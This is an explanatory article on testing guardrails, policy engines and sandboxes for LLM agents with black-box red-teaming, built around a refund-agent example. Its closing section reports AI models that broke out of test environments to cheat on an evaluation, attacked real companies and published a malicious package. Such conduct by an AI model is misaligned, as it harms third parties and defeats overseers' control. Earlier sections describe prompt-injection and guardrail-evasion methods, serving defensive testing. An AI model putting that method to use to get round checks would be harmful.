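# Black-box adversarial testing of authorisation and guardrail systems for LLM agents

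## Guardrails and authorisation checks in LLM agents

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts on other systems by calling tools, which are functions that look up an order, send an email, run code or move money. A wrong call can do serious damage, so operators put controls around the agent. A guardrail is a filter or model that screens the agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions for forbidden content or conduct. An authorisation check determines, before an action runs, whether the operator's policy allows the agent to take it for that user. The policy is the set of rules on what the agent may do, for whom and within what limits. A sandbox restricts where the action runs and what it can access.

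Black-box adversarial testing is one way to find out whether such controls work. Testers try to make the agent do something the policy forbids, seeing only the system's inputs and outputs. They do not have the policy, the tool definitions or a filter's word list.

A shop might let its customer-service agent refund up to $200, and only to the card that paid for the order. This rule illustrates most of what matters about guardrails and authorisation checks.

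### From a request to a tool call

A language model on its own produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, the model emits a structured request for one of them, and the application's code runs it and returns the result. The request is called a tool call, and the developer's definition of the tool, with its name, its arguments and the values they may take, is called the schema. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (by calling a function, for instance) and feeds the result into the next prompt.

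Suppose a customer writes that a $120 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund, and the policy permits every step taken in response. The application sends the model this message, the shop's instructions and the list of tools. The model emits a call to the order-lookup tool. The application runs it and returns the record, which shows that one kettle was delivered and that the customer paid $120 with a card ending 4417. The model then emits a call to the refund tool with the order number, the amount and that card. The application runs this call too, the payment system confirms it, and the model writes a reply to the customer.

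Now the same customer asks for the $120 to go to a different card, ending 9023, because the old account is closed. The policy forbids this refund even if the account is closed. If the model goes along with the request, its tool call is well formed and differs from the permitted one in a single argument. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a customer-service agent's call can be syntactically valid and still break a policy, because which rule applies often depends on records that the agent retrieves only during the conversation.

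In many systems, the prompt is the only safeguard against unauthorised actions. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the retail policy from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The policy tells the agent to authenticate every customer by email or by name and zip code, to refuse requests about anyone else's orders, and to get an explicit yes before changing anything. These rules are only instructions in a prompt, and a model can misapply them even without an attacker. Uddin and colleagues describe agents that retrieve the right record but later act on an outdated or incorrectly recalled version of it.

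Developers can design tools that make some forbidden actions impossible. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. Its example is a refund function that takes no order number because code supplies it. If the shop's code also supplies the card, the model cannot specify card 9023 in a refund call. The amount still needs a check unless code sets that too.

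### Where a control can sit, and what it reads

The survey *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) stresses that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. Its position also determines how much information it receives about each action. When an agent issues a refund, a gateway between the agent and its tools receives the whole call, including the card and amount. A monitor in the operating system's kernel observes nearly everything the agent's processes do, but not the contents, so it might record a connection to the payment provider but not whose card was refunded.

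| Control | Usual position | What it reads | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword or pattern list | On incoming text, replies or call arguments | A string of characters | Whether the string matches an entry |
| Trained classifier | On incoming text and replies | Text, against a fixed set of harm categories | Which category, if any, the text belongs to |
| Language model as reviewer | On text, or between a proposed call and its execution | Whatever its prompt contains: policy, conversation, call, evidence of permission | Allow or refuse, by judgement |
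| Deterministic policy engine | Between a proposed call and its execution | The call's arguments, the agent's limits, stored records | Whether the coded rules permit the call |
| Sandbox | Around the running code | File, network and process operations | Whether the operation stays inside the boundary |

A pattern list does little in the kettle example, because honest customers often mention other cards and a list that blocked the phrase would block them too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against relying on lists of known attack phrases because an attacker can rephrase endlessly. Patterns suit structured arguments better than prose, though *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that the coverage and precision of one such product depend on the policy its user writes.

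Trained classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma sort chat messages into fixed categories of harm. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes them as treating safety as "a property of text in isolation". *AgentTrust* notes that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that deletes every file on a machine will depend on the surrounding text, not on the deletion being irreversible. Both of the kettle refunds are harmless as text, so a classifier of this kind passes both, which is correct by its own standard.

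A language model acting as reviewer can do better if it is given the policy, the order record and the proposed call, because it can then compare 4417 with 9023. But its judgement may vary from run to run, and it can be manipulated in much the same way as the agent. NIST adds that models used as detectors may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor.

A deterministic policy engine uses code instead of judgement, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) sets out one specification, the Open Agent Passport, and includes a sample refund policy. Each refund request must include an amount, a currency and a reason code. The engine refuses the request if the amount exceeds the agent's limit per transaction, or if the currency or reason code is not on a list of accepted ones. With a $200 limit, these rules always stop a $350 refund. They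 do not stop the refund to card 9023, because the sample has no rule about cards and the shop would have to write one. Uddin and colleagues wrote twelve rules for their retail setting. One requires the order to belong to the authenticated customer. Another requires the refund to go to a payment method that appears in records the agent has read, which would catch a card number that the customer had just typed in.

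Some of these engines can do more than allow or block a call. The gate in *LedgerAgent* can also remove a call and tell the model which rule the call broke, so that the model can try something the rules permit. The Open Agent Passport has a third option, which passes the decision to a person, although the reference software did not yet implement it. *SAFETY SENTRY* also separates asking from refusing. If a customer's card account really has closed, the shop probably prefers asking to refusing.

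Finally, a sandbox would let both refunds through, because they go to a permitted payment provider by a permitted route and a sandbox does not check spending limits or whether the recipient is the right one. It stops code from reading files or opening connections that it should not. Uchibeke concedes that policy engines, in turn, offer no protection against attacks on the operating system's kernel or on the framework that is supposed to call the engine. An agent that both runs code and moves money therefore needs both a sandbox and a policy engine.

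### Harmful content and missing permission

A policy engine often performs a different check from a guardrail, not just a stricter one. Content screening determines whether a text or an action is of a bad kind, while authorisation determines whether a particular agent may take a particular action for a particular person at that time.

The difference predates language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates it with an airline. A boarding agent may print the list of passengers on a flight, but a reservation agent may not, because the airline wants the right level of management to review any police request for such a list. The printout is the same in either case, so examining it would not reveal whether the person holding it had the authority to print it.

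The same refund request can be allowed one day and forbidden the next if the requester's permission changes. Suppose a customer authorises an assistant to handle her orders, and the assistant asks an agent to refund $120 to her card. If she then withdraws the authorisation and the assistant repeats the request for the same order, amount and card, the agent must refuse. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) presents a benchmark built on such contrasts, in which the operation stays fixed and only the evidence of permission changes. In its tests, the content-safety model Qwen3Guard let through all 80 permitted requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

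That number doesn't measure how well Qwen3Guard can judge authorisation, because the researchers included it as a control, left it with its own harm categories and didn't ask it about permission. Two other models that did receive the policy judged all 160 requests correctly. So a language model can judge whether a request is authorised, at least in cases like these, but it has to be asked to do so and given the grant that is in force.

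An agent may be able to take an action without being authorised to take it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can delete the files in its workspace but has no permission to do so. Similarly, a shop's refund tool may well accept $5,000 as an amount even if the agent isn't authorised to refund that much.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

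One response is to limit what the agent can do to what it is authorised to do. Saltzer and Schroeder call this least privilege, meaning that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, but also because it leaves fewer programs to audit when misuse is suspected. For the shop, this means a refund tool that cannot pay out more than $200 or pay a stranger's card, whatever the model outputs.

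Even under least privilege, a program may use a permission it needs for one purpose to do something else. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep statistics, and it let users name a file to receive debugging output. When a user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

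Neither piece of code was wrong when its programmer wrote it. Hardy argues that the compiler failed because it ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. He proposed capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it, so that a user can direct the compiler only to files the user could already write to. Like the compiler, the refund agent has two sources of authority to keep apart, because it holds the shop's authority to pay out money and takes directions from customers. Supplying the card in code resembles Hardy's fix, since the destination then comes from the same source as the authority to pay it.

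David C argues that language models are worse than Hardy's compiler because a programmer could repair the compiler. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them, which makes it "inherently confusable". He advises designers to accept this and use ordinary code to limit what the system can do.

### Attacks by the user and attacks through planted text

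Two kinds of attacker exploit this confusion. In what NIST calls a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user, such as a customer who tries to talk the agent into paying card 9023. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never talks to the agent but plants text in something it will read, such as an email, a web page or a document. The main user is often the victim. For example, an honest customer asks about a broken kettle, and the agent opens a message planted by someone else and misdirects the refund.

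The customer starts with some authority over her own orders and tries to extend it, whereas the attacker who plants text starts with none. David C relays a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent would lose its refund tool while reading a stranger's email. Testers have to specify which attacker they are imitating, because a control that monitors the customer's messages may never examine the email.

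### Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing

Testers also have to state what they know about the system. NIST's security glossary defines *black box testing* as testing that assumes no knowledge of the internal structure or implementation of the thing under test. *Focused testing*, its name for grey-box testing, assumes some knowledge, and *White Box Testing* assumes explicit and substantial knowledge. A black-box tester of the refund agent chats with it as a customer would and checks which card receives the money. A grey-box tester does the same but also has the list of tools and the $200 limit. A white-box tester reads the policy code, the schemas and the filter's word list before starting.

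Outside attackers usually know something about the system they target. For example, a shop probably explains on its returns page that refunds go to the original card, and any attacker can read that. NIST allows for this by defining a black-box attacker as one who has little or no knowledge of the system and works through the interfaces open to ordinary users. Test designers therefore have to choose how much to tell the tester, and their choice affects how useful the result is.

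### The two ways a control can fail

A control can fail by allowing an action the policy forbids or by refusing one it permits. It is a breach if the forbidden refund actually reaches card 9023, and a false denial if the agent refuses the honest $120 refund to card 4417. A test that counts only breaches will give a perfect score to a control that refuses everything.

The way designers write the rules partly determines which error is more likely. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what is permitted and refusing everything else. A mistake in such a list tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Among current designs, the Open Agent Passport refuses a call when it finds no policy for it, while the gate in *LedgerAgent* treats a missing record as a problem only where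 a rule requires explicit evidence.

False denials can also weaken security. Jing and colleagues point out that users who keep running into them may switch the guardrail off or give the agent broader permissions, which removes the protection altogether.

Adjusting a guardrail's threshold does not always resolve the trade-off between catching unauthorised actions and allowing authorised ones. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested guardrails that use causal signals, which measure roughly how far other text in the context influenced a tool call, at every threshold on 48 authorised actions and 48 matching unauthorised ones. With Llama as the scoring model, a setting that never flagged a harmless authorised action missed 36 of the 48 unauthorised ones. With Gemma, it missed 30. For both models, settings that caught more unauthorised actions also flagged authorised ones. The test set is small,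 built from 24 underlying cases.

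## Deciding what the tester is allowed to know

The label "black-box" covers testers who know different amounts about the system. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on language models, applies it to attackers who see only a model's inputs and outputs but may read its refusals, revise their prompts and practise on a substitute model. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guardrail that Uber runs on customer-facing agents, assumes attackers who can send unlimited queries and know roughly what the agent is for. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which simulated customers try to talk a shop's agent into breaking its rules, is stricter. Its customers are "policy-blind", meaning they never see the policy, the agent's instructions or the tool definitions.

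"Grey-box" is even vaguer. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives insiders with limited authority and attackers in the supply chain as examples. A contractor who built the shop's refund tool would know its schema but perhaps not the refund policy, and a returns clerk would know the policy but not the schema. Both are grey-box attackers, but a control might stop only one of them.

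### What a test report should list

A report can avoid this problem by stating what the testers knew about each part of the system. The parts are the architecture (the controls and where they sit), the language model behind the agent and its version, any model that reviews the agent's actions, the policy text, the tool schemas, and the keyword or intent lists. An intent list describes in ordinary language the kinds of request a guardrail should allow or block, such as asking where an order is. The report should also give the reasons testers received when the agent refused something, and how many tries they had.

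For the refund agent, a shop could run one test with outsiders and another with people who have read the rules:

| Item | Blind tester | Informed tester |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | An AI agent answers customers and can issue refunds | Also: a policy engine checks every refund call |
| Model | Not told | Name and version |
| Policy text | The public returns page, which says refunds go to the original card | The whole policy, including the $200 limit |
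| Tool schemas | Not told | Names, arguments and permitted values |
| Keyword or intent lists | Not told | Complete lists |
| Reasons for denials | Whatever the agent writes to the customer | Also: the engine's own reason, read from a log |
| Number of tries | Five sessions of up to 20 messages | Five sessions of up to 20 messages |

The number of attempts allowed limits how much a tester can learn during the test, beyond what they knew at the start. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that researchers call attackers "adaptive" both when they know the defence and when they refine an attack through repeated queries. It proposes "defense-adaptive" for attackers who know the defence and "iterative-adaptive" for those who learn from the responses. A tester can be both, so a report that mentions only "adaptive attackers" leaves it unclear whether they knew the defence, learned from the responses, or did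 both.

Some tests need an eighth item, which is what the tester knows about the customer. In *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), simulated callers try to defraud a banking agent. Each scenario's script lists what the caller knows and does not know, and the caller can learn a protected detail only if the agent reveals it. In a preliminary run with one trial per task, four agents resisted between 49% and 65% of 107 attacks. The same agents might do worse against callers who had already bought the victim's details. If a shop accepts a name and zip code as proof of identity, as the one in τ-bench does, the victim's zip code is probably more useful to an impersonator than the refund tool's schema.

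### Attackers at three levels of knowledge

Pal and colleagues tested how much several of these items help an attacker. In their guardrail, a language model reads each message to the agent and each reply, and decides whether it fits a written list of allowed intents. Six models, including Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, played the attacker. They had a general description of the architecture at the lowest level of knowledge, the exact model behind the guardrail and the structure of its prompt at the next, and the word-for-word list of allowed intents at the highest. If an attack failed, they could try again over several turns.

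The verbatim list helped attackers most. Once they knew a guardrail existed, knowing the exact model gave them no further advantage. This is plausible because the list is roughly the guardrail's decision rule, while a model's name reveals little about what that rule blocks. In the worst case, when the most capable attacker had the full list, the guardrail still blocked over 85% of attacks. In all other cases it detected more than 90%.

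These results are encouraging, but they come from the system's own developers, who wrote the guardrail, chose the attackers and ran the test. They published the experiment as a short appendix without the number of attacks or a rate for each level. The attacking models also often refused to attack, in 17% to 71% of first turns depending on the case, because their makers had trained them not to write such prompts. Pal and colleagues call this a notable limitation, but do not report whether refusals counted as blocked attacks, which could change the results considerably. For example, if an attacking model refuses 50 of 100 assignments and the guardrail blocks 43 of the other 50 attacks, the guardrail scores 93% when refusals count as blocked and 86% when they are excluded.

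The figures also describe only messages and do not measure whether any money moved. This guardrail does not inspect the agent's tool calls, so an attack that gets past it has not necessarily caused a breach, because a later policy engine might still refuse the payment.

Rassul and Rashid (2026) used a similar design for *AgentShield*, which adds decoy tools to an agent's tool list and raises an alarm if the agent calls one. Some attackers knew only that a defence existed, some also knew the names of the decoys, and some knew everything about the defence. They planned 1,728 runs, covering 48 attacks, four models, three languages and three repetitions. But they break down the main results by model rather than by level of knowledge, so it is unclear how much each extra piece of information helped the attackers. Testers who use several levels of knowledge should publish a separate rate for each.

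### Attackers with and without the policy

For an agent that handles refunds or bookings, the policy text may be the most useful thing an attacker can have. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT, a multi-model attacker that uses this text. One of its language models analyses the target's policy and plans a strategy of persuasion, while another talks to the agent and reacts to its replies. The paper also introduces τ-break, which adapts the customer-service setting of τ-bench to test agents against manipulative customers who want something the policy forbids.

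CRAFT did better than generic jailbreaks, which included a widely copied role-play prompt, emotional manipulation and coercion. These prompts mostly aim to overcome a model's training against harmful content. That training has little to do with whether a passenger may change a ticket or a customer may receive $120 on a different card. An attacker who has read the policy knows which facts the decision depends on and can lie about them. However, the comparison does not show how much the policy text alone helped, because CRAFT also plans ahead and responds to what the agent writes.

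More recent agents resist CRAFT fairly well. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran CRAFT's 20 airline tasks four times each against an agent based on GPT 5.4. The attacks succeeded in 16 of 80 trials (20.0%) with no guard, 10 (12.5%) with a guard that checks each proposed change to a booking, and 7 (8.7%) with a second guard that follows the whole procedure from the start of the conversation. The difference of three successes between the guards is too small to rank them, especially as Kang and colleagues designed both.

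The customers in *TACT-Bench* have no policy to analyse. In one of its 17 scenarios, which is close to the kettle example, a customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the approval that the policy requires. Across the six agents tested, the agent failed in 28% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 48% (Mistral Large 3) of attacks. These rates are higher than the 20% for CRAFT, but the agents, tasks and scoring all differ, so the comparison does not show that attackers do better without the policy. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also count a failure when the agent takes no forbidden action but does not complete the permitted alternative that the customer asks for afterwards.

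Testers who cannot see the policy may still get different results depending on what else they are given. *TACT-Bench* gave its main attackers a cover story, a persona and a set of tactics to work through when the agent resisted. A "naive" version of the same attacker received only the goal and the facts of the case. Neither saw the policy, and the researchers did not build the tactics from gaps in the rules, since they wrote each attack first and then made sure that the policy prohibited its outcome. The average failure rate over the six agents was still about 39% with the prepared material and 20% without it. A report on a blind test should therefore include the testers' instructions as well as whether they had access to the policy.

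Human testers have also worked without seeing the policy, for instance in a public competition against a payment agent. Both people and models can make up for some of the missing information by reading the agent's refusals.

### What a denial discloses

Suppose the refund agent declines to send $120 to card 9023. It might reply that it cannot help, that it cannot make this refund, or that refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order. The last reply confirms a rule and identifies the part of the request that broke it, but it reveals nothing new if the rule is already on the returns page. A reply that the amount exceeds $200, however, would reveal a limit the shop may never have published, and a reply that the account has had too many refunds this month would reveal part of the shop's fraud screening.

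A tester who isn't told why requests were blocked can still learn about the rules by comparing the requests that went through with those that didn't. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, approximated the decision rules of commercial guardrails from their responses. Withholding reasons therefore slows a tester down but doesn't keep the rules secret from someone with enough tries.

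Withholding reasons can also make the agent less useful. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes an access-control system that explains its denials so that the agent can revise its plan or ask the user to clarify. In one example, planted text leads an agent to try to send a refund to an attacker. The system blocks the payment and warns the agent that the recipient does not match the user's request, and the agent then pays the right person. An honest customer needs an explanation too. If her old account really has closed and the agent tells her only that it cannot help, she doesn't know whether to look for the old card, ask for a member of staff or give up.

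*EXTree* (2026), a paper on access control, recommends feedback that people can act on but that does not expose the policy's full logic. It also describes an earlier system, KNOW, in which a separate set of rules governs how much a denial may disclose. The shop could do something similar by explaining the card rule, offering to pass the case to a person, and leaving the fraud screening out of its replies. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that helpful suggestions in a denial can lead an agent to undermine that denial, and that removing them barely reduced the agent's ability to recover from ordinary faults.

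A denial often reaches both the agent and the customer, who may see different text. The policy engine returns its reason to the agent, which then writes its own reply to the customer. In *TACT-Bench*, the simulated customer sees only that reply, not the tool calls or their results. But the agent might reveal the engine's reason, so the shop should assume that a persistent customer could obtain any reason given to the agent. An attacker who plants text in an email, by contrast, may never see a reply.

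### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secrecy

If attackers can learn a shop's rules, the shop may want controls that still work once they do. Auguste Kerckhoffs applied this idea to military ciphers in 1883, writing that a cipher system should not require secrecy and "should be able to be stolen by the enemy ..." (translation quoted in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park, 2026). *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) treats the broader principle, that a system's core should not depend on secrecy, as a norm for all of security.

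Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets that are easy to replace. A cipher's users can replace a stolen key in minutes, whereas replacing the whole system might take years. The refund agent has a few secrets of the same kind, such as customers' passwords and the shop's credentials with its payment provider. The $200 limit isn't one of them. If code compares every amount with the limit, an attacker who has read the code still cannot get $350. But a list of blocked phrases loses much of its value once an attacker has read it, and the shop cannot easily write another that works as well.

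Defenders of secrecy usually reply that it makes an attack take more work, and they are right. An attacker who doesn't know the rules has to spend time and attempts finding them, and may give up or be noticed first. The advantage that Pal and colleagues saw from the verbatim intent list supports this view. They consider a leak of that list a fairly low real-world risk, and they withhold their production prompt partly for security reasons. Park and Park, who argue against obscurity, accept that publishing details of a system can give attackers a roadmap.

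In Park and Park's model, hackers choose which systems to examine for flaws. Some would report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, and others would exploit it. Closed systems cost more to examine than open ones, and exploiters are more willing to bear the extra cost because exploiting a flaw usually pays better than reporting it. A hacker's chance of being first to find a flaw depends on their skill relative to everyone else examining the same system. Park and Park prove that in equilibrium, when no hacker would gain by choosing differently, an open system is more likely than a closed one to have its flaw found first by someone who will report it.

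So secrecy raises the cost of an attack in this model too, but it also drives away people who would have helped. The result requires a sufficiently large number of hackers, including some well-meaning ones who can examine open systems at no cost. It does not automatically hold if everyone faces even a small cost. It is also a theorem about incentives, not a measurement of real systems. The benefit of openness also depends on whether the owner can fix what people report, which is a further difficulty for LLM agents. A shop can add a missing rule about cards to its policy engine in an afternoon, but it has no comparable fix for a model that a good story sometimes persuades.

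A shop can give its rules to testers under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them or hiding them from everyone. This makes the rules easier to scrutinise for the people who will report flaws, but not for anyone else.

### Testing at two levels of knowledge

Giving the rules to some testers and not to others also lets the shop measure how much of its protection comes from secrecy. Suppose it runs 200 sessions with blind testers and 200 with informed ones, all trying to get a refund paid to a card that did not pay for the order. These numbers are invented:

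| Version of the agent | Breaches, blind | Breaches, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a secret phrase list | 4 of 200 | 36 of 200 |
| Policy engine that checks the card | 3 of 200 | 4 of 200 |

The informed test separates the two versions, which look equally safe in the blind test, at about 2% each. Keeping the phrase list secret was preventing about 32 breaches in 200 sessions, and the shop would lose that protection if the list leaked. Knowing the rules made almost no difference with the policy engine.

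The comparison works only if the tester's knowledge is the only difference, so both tests need the same goals, number of tries, agent version and scoring method. People who have read the policy cannot forget it, so the shop needs either separate, randomly assigned groups or a single group that does the blind test first, in which case practice may account for some of the difference. Using models as testers makes this easier because each new session starts without the policy. But a model may have seen the policy of a public benchmark such as τ-bench during training, so its sessions may not be blind.

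If the gap is small and both rates are low, the control probably does not depend on secrecy, at least against attackers like these. If both are high, attackers don't need the rules, so hiding them achieves little. A small gap may also mean that the informed testers never used what they were given. Reading some of their sessions or asking them will usually settle this.

The size of the gap also depends on the number of tries, because blind testers learn as they go. A gap measured over five short sessions may overstate how much secrecy protects against someone who can spend months on the same agent. The gap also does not show which piece of information mattered. Testing every combination of the first six items in the list would take 64 versions of the test, so starting with the two extremes and adding a level in between only if their results differ is more practical. Given Pal and colleagues'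 result, the intent or keyword list would be a sensible item to try first.

Whether to base a decision on the informed rate or the blind rate depends on how long the secret is likely to last and how easily the shop could replace it. Every clerk knows the card rule and many customers have read it, so only the informed rate is of much use for that rule. A fraud threshold that the shop changes every week is more like a cipher key, so the blind rate is a reasonable guide until the threshold leaks.

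## Setting up the test and finding which actions the control sees

Testers can only judge a control on the actions that reach it. Suppose the shop's agent can also run short scripts to tidy up order records, and the policy engine checks only calls to the refund tool. After five hundred sessions of customers asking for refunds, testers might find that the engine never lets money go to card 9023, but they would have learned nothing about the scripts.

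Before counting breaches, testers must find out which of the agent's actions the control receives. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure this.

### Paths, placements and outcomes

Guardscope starts from a list of action paths, the routes by which a model's decision can change something. Toyoda and colleagues found 15 by tracing how actions take effect in real harnesses, the programs that run a model and carry out its tool calls. Two paths that involve much the same code can count separately if only one of them passes a point where a control could sit. The researchers developed the list in discussion with two language models, with each side proposing paths and reviewing the other's. The list is careful, but this process doesn't prove it is complete.

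They then set out eight placements for the control, from no control to one in the operating system's kernel. For each path and placement, they worked out what should happen to an action. An action is "checked" if it passes a point where the control makes a decision, even a wrong one. It is "bypassed" if it passes no such point and nothing else blocks it. It is "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stops it.

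A refund to card 9023 counts as checked if the shop's engine receives it, even if the engine allows it by mistake. A script that contacts the payment provider directly bypasses the engine if the connection succeeds, and is prevented if the network refuses the connection.

Counting the outcomes in the researchers' analysis gives these totals for the 15 paths:

| Placement of the control | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the set-up | Bypassed |
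|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
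| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths cross no decision point above the kernel, so no combination of the other placements would check them. Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks gives the shop more information about calls it already checks, but does not add to the five paths it covers. A control in the kernel covers far more paths but cannot identify which tool or session an action belongs to. Most of the products Toyoda and colleagues classified use the placements with narrower coverage.

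### Comparing the control's log with the kernel's record

The table describes placements in general, but an organisation needs to know about the product it has installed. Guardscope's first stage analyses that product's source code. For each path, it uses a checklist of what the product would have to intercept and what code would count as evidence that it does. It then labels the path checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, and lists the supporting files.

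This is only a prediction, so the second stage runs the product. The test software installs it in one placement and sends an action the policy must refuse. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Without this step, a control that had started but was not yet enforcing anything would appear to have been bypassed.

The software then replays 15 fixed actions through a harness without a language model, so every run contains the same actions. A separate sensor records activity at the kernel, and guardscope compares this record with the control's log. If the sensor recorded a file write but the log contains no decision about that file, the action bypassed the control. If the log contains a refusal but the sensor recorded the write, the refusal failed and guardscope reports it.

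The results matched the predictions for the kinds of action tested, except that the kernel-level product covered fewer than the 13 of 15 paths that a kernel control could cover. With harness checks and a gateway in place, the controls received all seven tool calls in the workload and none of the other eight actions. The kernel-level product checked seven of those eight but missed one network action and all seven tool calls, because it had no hook, or point of interception, for them. On these counts the two arrangements together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not run them together.

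Blocking direct network access also worked as predicted, stopping two actions that the gateway never received. The kernel's record confirmed that neither action happened. For the simplest gateway placement, the counts were identical on two independently written harnesses, which suggests that they reflect where the control sits rather than a quirk of one harness.

The main weakness is that the 15 actions exercise only four of the 15 paths. The table's entries for the other 11, including everything that depends on the set-up, come from analysis alone. The actions are also not a sample of agents' everyday work, so seven out of 15 does not estimate the share of a shop's traffic that a control would check.

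A control can also have full coverage without being secure. Toyoda and colleagues did not measure whether the controls made good decisions or withstood an attacker, so a policy engine with full coverage would still do well in guardscope if its refund limit were $20,000 instead of $200.

### What the owner has to supply

An outside tester cannot measure coverage from the agent's replies. If $120 reaches card 9023, the engine may have checked the call and wrongly allowed it, or it may never have received it. If the money doesn't arrive, the engine may have refused the call, the network may have blocked the connection, or the model may never have made the call. The customer could read the same apology in all three cases. The shop needs to know which one happened, because rewriting a rule won't affect an action that the engine never receives.

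The shop therefore has to provide some things that no amount of chatting with the agent will produce:

- a list of every tool, program and connection that the agent can use, and where each control sits
- the controls' decision logs, with an identifier that links each decision to one action
- a separate record of what actually happened, which the controls cannot alter
- one harmless action that each control must refuse, to confirm that it is running
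- the versions of the agent, the controls and the policy, so that someone can repeat the test

The kernel can supply the separate record for files and programs. The record for refunds has to include the payment system's ledger, because the kernel's record does not contain the card number.

The testers don't need to see any of this. The shop can give the logs to an analyst who matches them with the sessions afterwards, so a blind test stays blind. If the shop won't share its logs with anyone, the test can still show whether customers managed to redirect a refund by chatting, but the report should claim no more than that.

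### Simulated tools, dummy data and written permission

A test that breaks a control carries out a forbidden action, so the action has to be harmless. The shop can replace the refund tool with a simulated one that takes the same arguments, writes each refund to a test ledger and returns a realistic confirmation. The simulated tool has to enforce the same limits as the real one. If the real tool rejects unknown cards and the simulated one accepts them, the test will record breaches that could not happen in the shop.

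The customers and orders should be invented too, and marked so that staff can recognise them if they turn up elsewhere. An unusual string in each dummy address would do. The agent shouldn't be able to tell from the mark that it is in a test, because it might then behave differently.

Written permission should name the systems, accounts and dates, the people who may run the test, and the person who can stop it. The shop can only give permission for what it owns. If the test would touch the payment provider's systems, the provider has to agree as well, which is another reason to simulate them.

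The agent also has to be connected to the simulated tool rather than the real one. This is worth checking because tests at several well-resourced organisations reached real systems in 2026.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026). Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and described three incidents among 141,006 runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That search had missed some records, and a fourth incident emerged in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers all four. A wider search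 of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests, and neither of them knew that it did.

In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it in the hour or so before the repository removed it. When Anthropic reported the first three incidents, it had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed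 anything.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had mostly described the real internet as a simulation. Its September report was more critical of the models. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1% as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

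The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and isolation is the part a tester can fix.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident during a hacking exercise in which agents were deliberately given internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

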